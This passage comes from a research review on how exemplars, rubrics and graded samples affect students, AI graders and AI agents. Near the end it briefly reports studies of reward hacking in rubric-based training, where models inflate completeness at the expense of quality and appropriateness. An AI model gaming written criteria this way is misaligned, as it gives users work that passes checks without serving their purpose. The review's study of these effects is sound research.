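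The case for using a sample on a different topic from the assignment is clearer, because a student can hardly borrow facts from an essay about something else. Kay and colleagues advise against exemplars that are too similar to the assignment, but no experiment has tested the same exemplars with assignments on the same topic and on a different one. Changing the topic also leaves the structure just as easy to copy. Students in the proposal trial chose their own topics, and one still found it easy to make a proposal look like the sample. A student can even undo the precaution by asking an AI model to apply the sample's structure to the assigned topic.

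None of these researchers varied the stakes, so their studies don't show whether students copy more when a grade is at stake. It is plausible that they do, because imitating an essay that earned an A is safer than trying something new, and students have more to lose by experimenting when the grade matters more.

There is more evidence that students copy when they find the task hard. Charney and Carlson's students picked up unnecessary facts when they wrote about the more difficult experiment. Among the eight students with unlimited AI in the study by Christenson and colleagues, those who found the essay harder accepted more of the AI's suggestions (a correlation of 0.81). The physics students who collected model sentences were often writing in a second language. If difficulty is the main cause, the students who copy most are also the least prepared to work without an exemplar. They may need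 more help with the subject or the language before they can use an exemplar for anything except copying.

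## Studies of confidence and persistence after seeing excellent work

Students who find a task hard may copy an excellent sample, or they may decide they could never produce such work and give up. An exemplar conveys a standard, and students who compare it with their own draft learn how far the draft falls short. Sadler regards this comparison as a condition for improvement, but it helps only students who keep working.

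### An online course in which students graded each other

Rogers and Feller (2016), in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, studied a large online course with one graded writing assignment. Each student who submitted an essay also had to grade at least three classmates' essays from 0 to 9. The essays were assigned at random, so chance decided whether a student read ordinary or outstanding work. This created a natural experiment among the 5,740 students who completed both parts.

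Rogers and Feller measured the quality of the essays each student read by averaging other graders' scores for the first three. They then checked who earned a certificate, which required a final grade of at least 85 out of 100. The organisers had announced that they would not grade on a curve, so classmates' high scores did not lower anyone's grade.

About 68% of students who read essays of average quality earned the certificate, compared with 64% of those who read essays more than one standard deviation above average. Among the 100 students who read the very best sets, only 45% earned it, 23 percentage points fewer than among those who read average essays. That gap is larger than the one between students who wrote a perfect essay themselves (93%) and those who wrote an average one (75%). Reading poor essays neither helped nor harmed students.

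The 45% figure comes from only 100 students, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%. Rogers and Feller had predicted a steady decline as the essays got better, and noticed the sharp drop at the top only when they looked more closely. A broader comparison is more reliable. Among the fifth of students who read the best essays, 64% earned a certificate, compared with 68% of everyone else (p = 0.02).

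That fifth contains about 1,150 students, so a four-point gap means about 46 fewer certificates. The 100 students who read the very best essays account for roughly half of that shortfall. Compared with the rest of the course, a student's chance of a certificate was about 23 points lower after reading nearly perfect essays, but only about two points lower after reading very good ones.

Rogers and Feller describe the effect as quitting, although a student could also miss the certificate by finishing the course with a grade below 85. They expected the effect to be largest among weaker writers but found no sign of this. Their data could have revealed such a difference only if it had been about as large as the main effect.

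### The follow-up experiment

Rogers and Feller recruited 361 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to find out why excellent essays discourage students. Everyone wrote a short answer to an essay question from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each person then graded two excellent or two poor answers, assigned at random. The researchers had written all four answers, and outside raters later placed the excellent ones in the top tenth of all the answers and the poor ones in the bottom tenth.

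| | Graded excellent essays | Graded poor essays |
|---|---|---|
| Thought their own essay was better | 30% | 97% |
| Felt able to write one as good (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 6.53 |
| Saw this kind of writing as part of who they are (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Chose to write a second essay | 27% | 43% |

In a statistical analysis, people's belief that they could match the essays accounted for the difference in who wrote again, while their sense of identity did not. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because people rated their ability to match the particular essays they had read. Someone whose confidence had not changed would still give a lower rating after reading a better essay.

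The offer of a second essay came with a 50-cent bonus for the best quarter of answers. People who had just read two excellent essays had good reason to think they would not win it, so declining may have been sensible. That explanation does not apply to the online course, where students were not competing for certificates.

No group graded average essays, so it may be that the poor essays encouraged people, not that the excellent ones discouraged them. Rogers and Feller think this is unlikely because poor essays did not help students in the online course.

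*Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, a page in FORRT's replication database, lists one later attempt to repeat the finding, by Cho in 2019. Cho found the same discouragement among traditional college students but not among nontraditional ones, a term that usually covers older students and those with jobs or families. This doesn't establish that older students are unaffected, since the median age in the original study's online course was 34.

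### Misjudging what is typical, and judging a goal out of reach

Suppose most essays on a course score between 55 and 65 out of 100, and a student who would earn 60 reads three that scored 85. The student may assume that most classmates write this well and conclude that their own work is far behind, when it is in the middle. Rogers and Feller think this happened in the online course. They cite research on reference bias, people's tendency to compare themselves with whichever group is most noticeable.

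Another student may know that 85 is rare but see it as the level to aim for, and decide they will never reach it. Rogers and Feller cite a 1997 study by Lockwood and Kunda in which people felt better about themselves after comparing themselves with "superstars" if similar success seemed attainable, and worse if it did not. According to the psychologist Abraham Tesser, people who cannot match others protect their self-image by trying less or by deciding the activity does not matter to them. The lower identity scores in the follow-up experiment fit this account.

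A teacher can correct the first student's mistake by saying that only one essay in twenty scores 85. This does not help the second student reach that score. They need a target closer to their current level or some idea of how to reach 85.

Rogers and Feller could not tell how much each mechanism contributed. They tried to survey the online students about how they expected to perform relative to their classmates, but problems with data collection made the answers unusable. An experiment could help separate the mechanisms by having all students read the same excellent essays and telling half of them how unusual those essays are. If the informed half persisted more than the others, misjudging what is typical would explain at least part of the discouragement.

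Students in the online course had to grade the essays themselves, whereas an exemplar comes with a stated level. This should make students less likely to mistake excellent work for typical work. Rogers and Feller similarly expect employee-of-the-year awards to do little harm, because everybody knows the winner is exceptional, but expect casual praise in a team meeting to do more. Posting one superb essay with no grade or comment is closer to casual praise.

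### Students who say that exemplars gave them confidence

Researchers who interview students usually report the opposite effect. They focus on self-efficacy, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can do a particular task. Hawe and Dixon (2016), in *Assessment for learning*, studied a 12-week course for practising teachers who were upgrading a diploma to a degree. The class first analysed one annotated exemplar with the lecturer, then discussed others of varying quality in small groups. From the second week, students brought in their own drafts and compared them with the exemplars.

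One student, Justine (a pseudonym), at first found the exemplars "confusing and somewhat intimidating" because she did not think she could write that well. Her confidence grew as she learned more about the subject and saw that there were many ways to succeed. Another, Margie, began to think "I can do better than that" after seeing work across the range of quality. Her remark suggests that the weaker exemplars contributed to her confidence, and people who read only excellent essays could not have gained confidence in this way.

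The study is small and probably biased in favour of exemplars. Hawe taught the course, though Dixon recruited and interviewed the students. Only nine of the 18 students agreed to take part, and only five gave interviews. The interviews took place at the end of the course or just after it, so they would have missed any student who dropped out because of the exemplars, which is the effect Rogers and Feller found.

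Hawe and Dixon later studied three classes of 57, 39 and 35 trainee teachers. Research Outreach's *How to use exemplars and rubrics to improve student outcomes* (2021), a summary that the two researchers approved, concludes that exemplars can raise self-efficacy. The evidence came from class observations, students' work and interviews with students, so it cannot show how confident the same students would have been without exemplars. In the German trial by Peltzer and colleagues, which had a comparison group and measured self-efficacy before and after, a rubric and an ideal essay improved students' writing but not their confidence.

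Teachers seem to expect both effects. Lecturers told Hawe and colleagues that they used exemplars to reduce anxiety and to make students feel "I can do this". But the researchers concluded that these lecturers showed extracts instead of whole pieces partly to protect students' motivation. One lecturer, Kathryn, used only A-grade work and asked students how to improve it. She was impressed by how many faults they found. Finding faults in A-grade work may also make students feel less intimidated by it.

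Dixon, Hawe and Hamilton (2019), in *The case for using exemplars to develop academic self-efficacy*, accept that exemplars can damage confidence and argue that teachers can limit the damage by making exemplars a sustained part of a course. Justine's experience fits this, since she had weeks to get over her first reaction. Participants in the follow-up experiment read two essays and then had to decide at once whether to write again. The findings from the interviews and the experiments may both be correct for the situations studied. However, no researcher has randomly assigned students to either a single exposure or several weeks of guided work with the same excellent samples.

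### Whether weaker learners gain more from weaker models

If a distant goal discourages people, a weaker student might learn more from someone closer to their own level. In research on learning by observation, the psychologist Dale Schunk distinguishes mastery models, who perform without mistakes, from coping models, who struggle at first and gradually improve. Watching a fellow student struggle and then improve can persuade observers that they could do the task too.

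Braaksma, Rijlaarsdam and van den Bergh (2002), in *Observational Learning and the Effects of Model-Observer Similarity*, tested whether learners benefit from attending to a model of similar ability. The participants were 214 Dutch pupils aged about 14, learning to turn a diagram of a claim and its supporting arguments into a short text. Braaksma's doctoral thesis, *Observational learning in argumentative writing* (2002), describes the experiment in detail.

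One group practised by writing. The other two watched pairs of people do the same tasks while thinking aloud, first on video and in a later session live. One person in each pair did the task well and the other did it less well. For a diagram about why city life is better than village life, for example, the weaker writer listed all the arguments before adding support, while the better writer supported each argument as it came up. Both groups of observers saw the same pairs, but one group had to say which writer did worse and what was wrong, and the other had to say which did better and what was good.

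The researchers also gave pupils a verbal aptitude test beforehand. The next table shows the writing scores that Braaksma's estimates imply for pupils with average test scores and for pupils three points (about one standard deviation) below or above average. Where aptitude made no significant difference within a group, the table shows the same writing score for all pupils in that group.

| Test | Pupil's aptitude | Practised writing | Focused on weaker writer | Focused on better writer |
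|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first session | Lower | 5.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| | Average | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| | Higher | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| After second session | Lower | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| | Average | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| | Higher | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

Braaksma and colleagues conclude that weaker learners gain more from focusing on weaker models and better learners from focusing on better ones. The results fit this conclusion, but the advantage for weaker pupils is modest, at 0.4 points after the first session and about 0.6 after the second, on tests with a standard deviation of about 2. The conclusion also rests on a significant link between aptitude and writing in one group of observers but not in the other, which does not establish that the two groups differed. The study also randomly assigned whole classes to the three groups, and there were only nine classes.

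By the second test, weaker pupils who had only practised did at least as well as those who had focused on the weaker writer. Braaksma suggests observation helps most when a task is completely new, because beginners who are not also trying to write can concentrate on learning.

The researchers did not measure confidence, and the people on video talked about planning and checking their texts without expressing doubts about their ability. Braaksma's main explanation is that a weaker pupil finds it easier to see what a weaker writer is doing wrong, especially with a better writer for comparison. All the observers saw both writers, so the results support asking weaker pupils to study the faults in a poor piece beside a good one, but not showing them only poor work.

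### Choosing the level of a sample

A teacher choosing a sample for a student should probably pick something a step above that student's current work. An essay that earned 70 gives a student who would earn 60 something to work toward, and is less likely to seem out of reach than one that earned 85. The online course offers some support for this, since seeing very good essays lowered a student's chance of earning a certificate much less than seeing nearly perfect ones did. But no experiment has matched samples to each student's level and measured who persisted.

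In a class where students would earn anything from 45 to 75, no single sample suits everyone. Rogers and Feller speculate that it may help to show less excellent work alongside excellent work, which also teaches students to judge quality, or to point out straight away that an excellent piece is unusual. A teacher could do both by showing samples of varying quality, each labelled with its grade and the rough share of students who reach it.

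A teacher could keep excellent work in the set and still make it look attainable by showing an early draft of the 85-point essay beside the final version. Students would see the writer improve, much as they would with a coping model. This is also untested, but unlike a label saying that the essay is rare, it addresses the belief that a goal is out of reach.

The level of work that best motivates a student may differ from the level the student has to reach. If a professional course requires 85 points to pass, a student who sees only a 70-point essay may feel encouraged and then fail. The teacher would have to present that essay as a first target and also state the passing score.

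## Experiments with AI models given criteria, graded samples or both

The effects of exemplars are easier to test on AI models than on students. Researchers can't erase a student's memory of an exemplar, so they have to compare different students, who vary in ability and in how easily they get discouraged. With a model, a researcher can run the same task with a rubric, with graded samples and with both, starting afresh each time so that nothing carries over. The text given to the model, including any rubric or samples, is called the prompt.

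*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares writing a prompt to setting an assessment. Both require deciding beforehand what the result should contain and what would count as adequate. When prompting, most people skip this step and reword the prompt until the output looks acceptable. The paper also cites research in which rephrasing a question or reordering the samples changed a model's answers, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

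Most experiments have models grade work, because researchers can check a model's grades against a human's. Much less is known about whether graded samples help a model produce better work.

### Graded samples for models that mark

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) had three OpenAI models from 2024 mark students' short answers to questions on data structures, computer networks and science. Each prompt contained the question and the answer, and asked for a grade from 0 to 100. Some prompts also included five answers to the same question with the instructor's grades, either picked at random or chosen as the most similar to the answer being marked.

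Each cell in the table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the instructors', followed in brackets by the model's typical error in points, calculated so that large errors count for more.

| Subject | No samples | Five random samples | Five similar samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | 0.64 (20.6) | 0.80 (14.9) | 0.88 (11.7) |
| Computer networks | 0.51 (26.8) | 0.72 (21.3) | 0.80 (18.6) |
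| Science | 0.60 (31.8) | 0.70 (28.0) | 0.77 (25.2) |

GPT-4 improved in the same way. So did o1-preview, except that similar samples helped it slightly less than random ones on the networking answers.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning how strict the instructor was, as with the human markers who used benchmark letters. Strictness cannot explain all of it, because the correlations with the instructor's marks also rose, and marking every answer ten points higher would not change a correlation. The samples may also have conveyed knowledge of the subject, since a sample with full marks contains the right answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest using such samples when a course has no written solution.

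The similar samples may have worked even more simply, by letting the model copy the grade of a matching answer. The data structures collection has about 30 graded answers per question, and some of them probably say almost the same thing as the new one. A model that copies their grades can mark accurately without any grasp of the standard.

Samples can also help by showing where one score ends and the next begins. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier project, GUIDE, in which a few samples near the boundaries between scores substantially improved how well models followed a rubric. Sadler wanted most triplets at the border between pass and fail for a similar reason. *Implicit Grading Bias* also cites a comparison in which models graded more generously than instructors and were better at recognising strong work than at distinguishing weaker pieces. If that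 is typical, samples of weak work should help a model grade more than samples of strong work.

### What a rubric adds

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a rubric helped GPT-4o mark students' proofs by induction, which establish a first case and then show that each case implies the next. Human graders had marked the answers to four questions with a seven-item rubric that covered steps such as proving the first case. GPT-4o always received five similar graded proofs, either with or without the rubric. The rubric made its marks significantly more accurate on two of the four questions and made little difference on the others.

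No model received the rubric without samples, so the experiment cannot show whether the rubric or the samples helped more. The rubric also had the same advantage as in the American proposal trial, because the grades the model was meant to match had been set with it.

Rubrics matter more when the marker has no other guidance. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that uses a leading model once per exam to extract a rubric, then leaves the marking to small, cheap models. With the rubric, these models gave answers the same scores as the most expensive models did, and differences between the markers accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without it, scores rose, the markers disagreed more, and the amount of reasoning each model did began to affect the scores.

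Nearly all of that rubric's value came from the official answer it contained. For an exam question with one correct solution, such a model answer conveys almost the whole standard. Essays have no equivalent, so the results for them are mixed. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models scored Estonia's national school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters did. But in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), which examined graduate students' academic writing in English as a second language, human assessors almost always agreed more closely with each other than with the models. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of studies from 2022 to August 2025, concludes that agreement depends heavily on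 context.

In the study of graduate writing, the models also agreed with each other much more than with the humans. If a user checks one model's grade by asking another model, the two may therefore agree because they share a bias.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gives three reasons why a model with a rubric can still differ from human markers. It may apply the criteria inconsistently, give scores that nobody can trace to particular passages, or use the scale differently from people. The proposed method fixes the interpretation of each criterion, ties each judgement to evidence in the text and then aligns the scores with human scoring. It agreed with human scores better than the alternatives did in most of the settings tested. A rubric can do much to solve the first two problems. The third concerns the level of quality, and correcting it presumably requires work that people have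 already scored.

### Criteria written from graded samples

In 2014 Sadler proposed that assessors grade a piece of work first and then write down the reasons for the grade. Several research groups have automated something similar. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026), a model writes a rubric for a question and uses it to score a batch of student answers. Another model compares the scores with human scores, diagnoses the errors and revises the instructions for writing the rubric. The cycle then repeats. The revised instructions improved scoring on most questions, and the rubrics often outperformed those experts had provided.

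The experts were at a disadvantage because most existing rubrics are written for human raters, whose experience fills the gaps in the wording. A rubric that is clear to an experienced teacher may be unclear to a model, much as it is to a new student.

People can take part in the same process. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a system that collects the answers on which the model and an expert disagree, along with the model's reasoning, and uses them to improve the rubric. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, teachers marked a quarter of the written submissions by hand, compared their marks with GPT-4o's, and reworded the rubric where the two differed systematically. Major changes were rare, and most revisions clarified ambiguous criteria. The teachers stopped there to avoid fitting the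 rubric to one model and one batch of answers.

Models write worse criteria without examples to work from. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that rubrics written by ordinary models matched human-written ones poorly, but improved when the model first retrieved rubrics for related questions.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria derived from preferred and rejected texts may reflect irrelevant features of the particular pairs chosen. If all the better essays in a set happened to open with a local street, a model might write "begins with a local example" into the rubric. Students can draw the same wrong lesson from exemplars, but the model's mistake is easier to catch because a teacher can read the rubric and delete the line.

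### A test of judgement with a rubric, samples, both or neither

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton compared all four conditions. They had models judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks from AI systems. These proposals have no right answer to score against, so the standard has to come from experienced researchers.

Ten researchers judged 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 45 research questions. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, scored each one from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The scale defined a 1 as comparable to typical language model output and a 5 as comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher. Like Sadler's example of the provincial newspaper, the scale refers readers to work they already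 know.

The scale did not bring the researchers into agreement. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another for the same question, researchers outside their pair agreed only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence after discussing the proposals.

Baig and colleagues built the test from such confident judgements, keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on 77% of the resulting 92 pairs. That figure covers only the clearest cases and doesn't measure how often experts agree in general. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the pairs, so the test partly measures that person's taste.

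Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which a rubric with fixed weights might settle. In 23%, they disagreed about facts that neither a rubric nor a graded sample can settle, such as how well a technique would work in new situations.

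Each model had to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. The rubric was the one the researchers had used. The samples were the proposals for 30 other questions, with the researchers' scores, rankings and any written comments, so they closely resembled Sadler's triplets. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the 19 models and the average for all 19, calculated here from the published figures.

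| Model | Neither | Rubric | Samples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Average of 19 models | 47 | 52 | 54 | 55 |

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a difference of a few points within one row means little. The averages are less noisy, but all the models judged the same pairs, so any quirks in those pairs affect every row. On average, models judged about as accurately with the samples as with the rubric, and adding the samples to the rubric raised accuracy by about three points. Twelve models did better with both than with the rubric alone, and six did worse.

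Baig and colleagues report the results with the rubric alone as their main ones, and the best of these is Fable 5's 60%. Kimi K3 scored higher, at 66%, with both the rubric and graded samples, but that is the highest of 76 figures, so it is likely partly due to luck.

They preferred the rubric because of how the models explained their choices. Models that had seen samples often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The researchers think these models were not learning to judge proposals in a way that would carry over to new ones. Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not match what produced its answer, so the explanations are weak evidence at most. The simple rules also suited the task, because knowing a person's favourite techniques is a reasonable way to predict that person's scores. And the researchers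 themselves had agreed no better than chance on the judgements attached to many of the samples, so the samples may not have reflected a common standard.

One instruction in the rubric also failed. It asked researchers not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, and the models read the same instruction. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, the question drove the models' choices 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question worked better than the instruction, raising accuracy by 17 percentage points, although that is only about three of the 18 pairs concerned.

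A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. More reasoning effort raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but the other models showed no comparable gain.

Newer models were not clearly better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56% with the rubric, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%.

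AI has done better on other tests. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses reporting that AI now exceeds a human expert baseline in "experimental research taste". The low scores on safety proposals may therefore reflect the difficulty of learning one group's preferences more than a general weakness in judging research.

### Samples for models that produce work

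No published trial seems to have given AI models the same task with criteria, with a finished sample, and with both, then had experts judge the results. The closest evidence concerns how well model-written work meets written criteria and how models use finished work they can consult.

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, reanalysed a study in which three Korean language and literature majors scored six essays by students and 24 by four AI models, using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more than the students'. They got full marks in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of the 72 for suitable formality. But the students had the highest average, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing.

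The readers agreed only weakly on creativity and phrasing, the criteria that are hardest to put into words. This doesn't show in a total score, because a model can come out well ahead by getting full marks on everything the rubric defines sharply. The sample is very small, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning who wrote the essays in an earlier phase, so the size of the gap matters less than which criteria produced it.

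Models can also fall short of finished work even when they can consult it. Claude Opus 4.6 had summaries of published research when it wrote the proposals for Baig and colleagues, who kept only the best after several rounds of selection. The researchers gave 1,071 overall ratings, of which 20 were a 5, the level of a full-time researcher, and 776 were a 2 or a 3. There were no proposals written without summaries for comparison, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether the summaries helped.

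*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on a much larger scale. AI agents used material retrieved from a corpus to write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computing, and the benchmark compared these with the work human researchers in those areas went on to do. In blind ratings, experts placed the AI proposals closest to human papers from 2026 in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The agents often found the directions the researchers were taking, but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

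A model might also copy the content of a sample, and no trial seems to have counted what models borrow, as Charney and Carlson counted the facts students borrowed. Baig and colleagues guarded against copying when they generated proposals meant to be as realistic as 93 written by human researchers. They had Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have motivated each human proposal, discarded questions that revealed the proposal's main insights, and generated new proposals from the rest. Without such a safeguard, a model given a finished report on the subject of its task could reword the report's findings, and a reader might mistake the result for independent work.

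### Expert rubrics and expert work as test standards

Companies that test models on professional work have to set down expert standards in a form that others can apply. OpenAI has used both long rubrics and finished work. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own criteria, which might award points for advising an emergency call and deduct them for a dangerous suggestion. There are more than 48,000 distinct criteria in total, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each one that applies to its conversation. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

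These criteria are much more specific than "a logical progression of ideas", which helps explain why a model can apply them reliably. But each list fits only one task, like the checklist that Bouwer and colleagues tested, so the physicians had to write thousands of lists.

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, uses finished professional work as its standard. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks from their jobs along with their own finished work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's version with the professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round of tests, matched or beat the professional on just under half the tasks.

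Experts who compare a piece of work with a professional's sample can reward an approach that nobody listed in advance. They don't need to define good work because they only have to recognise the better of two pieces, which is what Sadler thought people do best. But a verdict of "better" doesn't show by how much or why, and the standard depends on which professional supplied the sample. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with them on 66%.

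An employer can also use its own expectations as the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index of general ability.

Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* found almost the reverse, with models better at finding a direction than at working out a concrete approach.

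The standards differ enough to explain some of the conflict. *IdeaTaste* scores a model by how closely its proposals match what a whole community chose to do, while Hall and Myers asked whether a model could beat one eminent researcher. Such a researcher's published questions are hard to beat because the researcher and the journals have already selected them. A study's design may be easier to improve on, because methods advance after publication. The fields also differ, and the models may be better at designing studies in political economy than in machine learning.

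## Specifying the expected standard when work is delegated to an AI agent

Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent wants the finished work, whether or not the agent learns from doing it. So unlike a teacher, they can hand over every useful sample and note at once. They can also accept a copied structure if it suits the task, but not copied facts.

### How an agent differs from a student

A student still remembers something of the exemplars they studied two months ago, but an agent starts each task without the samples it read for the last one, unless someone has stored them where it can find them. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a similar limitation in simple AI graders, which often mark each answer with no memory of earlier decisions.

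People usually store such material in files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found examples or snippets in about 63% of the instruction files that developers write for agents. Another format is the skill, a folder with instructions and supporting files. An agent at first sees only the skill's name and description, reads the instructions when it starts using the skill, and opens the other files as needed (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, 2026). Graded samples stored in a skill can therefore be available for every task but take up space in the agent's context only when needed.

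In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills raised agents' average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. Short and medium-length skills added about 20 percentage points, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7, and skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate. The benchmark did not separate the effects of steps, examples and code, so examples may account for little of the gain.

An agent also needs no encouragement. Reading excellent essays led some students to give up, but no published experiment seems to have found anything similar in an AI model. An engineer at Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks early as it neared what it took to be the limit on how much text it could hold. The amount of text caused this, not its quality, but long samples would add to that amount.

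A strong model may already know the genre. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples no longer improved strong models' mathematical reasoning and mainly affected the format of their answers. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. An agent has probably seen many business reports in training, but it cannot know what a particular manager will accept, and samples are most useful for showing that.

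### Which findings from education carry over

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 score school essays on separate criteria, such as ideas and word choice. They then added some context and three scored essays (high, medium and low) to the rubric. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters rose on every criterion, in most cases significantly, while Llama 3.1's results were mixed. Because the researchers added the context and the sample essays together, the samples may not account for all of the improvement.

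In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) gave older models pairs of answers from online forums, one popular and one unpopular, and asked for a new answer. On one forum, ChatGPT did better with two popular answers as examples than with no examples in about 64% of cases. When it received pairs and had to analyse the difference before writing, it beat the no-example version in 76% of cases. The scores came from automated measures, not readers.

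Models can copy samples more literally than students do. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave four models eight examples of a classification task in which the category names were nonsense words. The models then favoured those words for a new item and gave the sensible answer a probability below 0.2%. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) found that too many examples in a prompt also made some models less accurate at classifying software requirements.

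| Finding or advice from education | With AI models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graded samples help markers apply the same standard | Supported | Zhao and colleagues; Huynh and colleagues |
| Writers borrow incidental features of a sample | Supported | *In-Context Fixation* |
| Weak samples beside good ones help writers more than good ones alone | Supported, with older models | Gao and Das |
| Adding exemplars to a rubric reduces its benefit | Contradicted, slightly, for models that judge | Baig and colleagues |
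| A standard needs many samples at each level | Partly contradicted | *The Few-shot Dilemma* |
| A rubric improves a draft more than exemplars do | Untested | |
| Notes make a sample more useful | Untested | |
| Writers should draft before seeing samples | Untested | |
| Excellent samples discourage some people | Untested | |

Most of this support comes from models that grade or classify, not from models that write.

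### Rules for whatever anyone can check

Suppose an analyst at a furniture retailer wants an agent to write a two-page summary of each month's customer complaints, which the operations manager will use to decide what to fix. (The company, its figures and the samples below are invented.) The analyst starts with the purpose and a few rules.

> After reading the summary, the manager should be able to decide what to fix first. Use no more than two pages. Count every complaint once, so that the categories add up to the total. List the complaint numbers behind each figure in a separate file. Report every complaint that mentions an injury, however few there are. Do not name customers.

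Anyone can check these rules without judging the quality of the writing. The rule about injuries is a minimum requirement, so a summary that breaks it fails.

There is good evidence that models can apply specific criteria like these, including the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. In *UpBench* (2025), experts turned clients' job posts into 5 to 20 checkable criteria, each labelled critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The support for a short list comes more from practitioners' experience. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises people who write test tasks for agents to put the goal first and describe the end result instead of the steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends short prompts that describe what good work looks like. The results for long skills also support keeping the list short.

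### A faulty version with rules alone

The analyst tries the rules on May's complaints, and the agent's summary includes this paragraph.

> We received 198 complaints in May. Delivery accounted for 88, product quality for 57, returns for 35 and other matters for 18. No complaint mentioned an injury. We recommend faster deliveries, stricter quality checks and a simpler returns process.

The paragraph follows every rule, but the manager cannot use it to make a decision. Each recommendation just rewords a category as an instruction. The paragraph does not show whether late deliveries are a new problem, where they happen or what causes them.

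The analyst could add rules requiring a comparison with April and a breakdown by depot. The agent might then supply both for every category, even those that had not changed, and bury the one comparison that mattered. Models trained to satisfy written criteria do something similar. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such model gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training medical models this way raised their coverage of the listed items by five points but lowered the appropriateness of their answers by 28. This evidence is indirect, because training changes a model far more than a list of rules in a prompt does.

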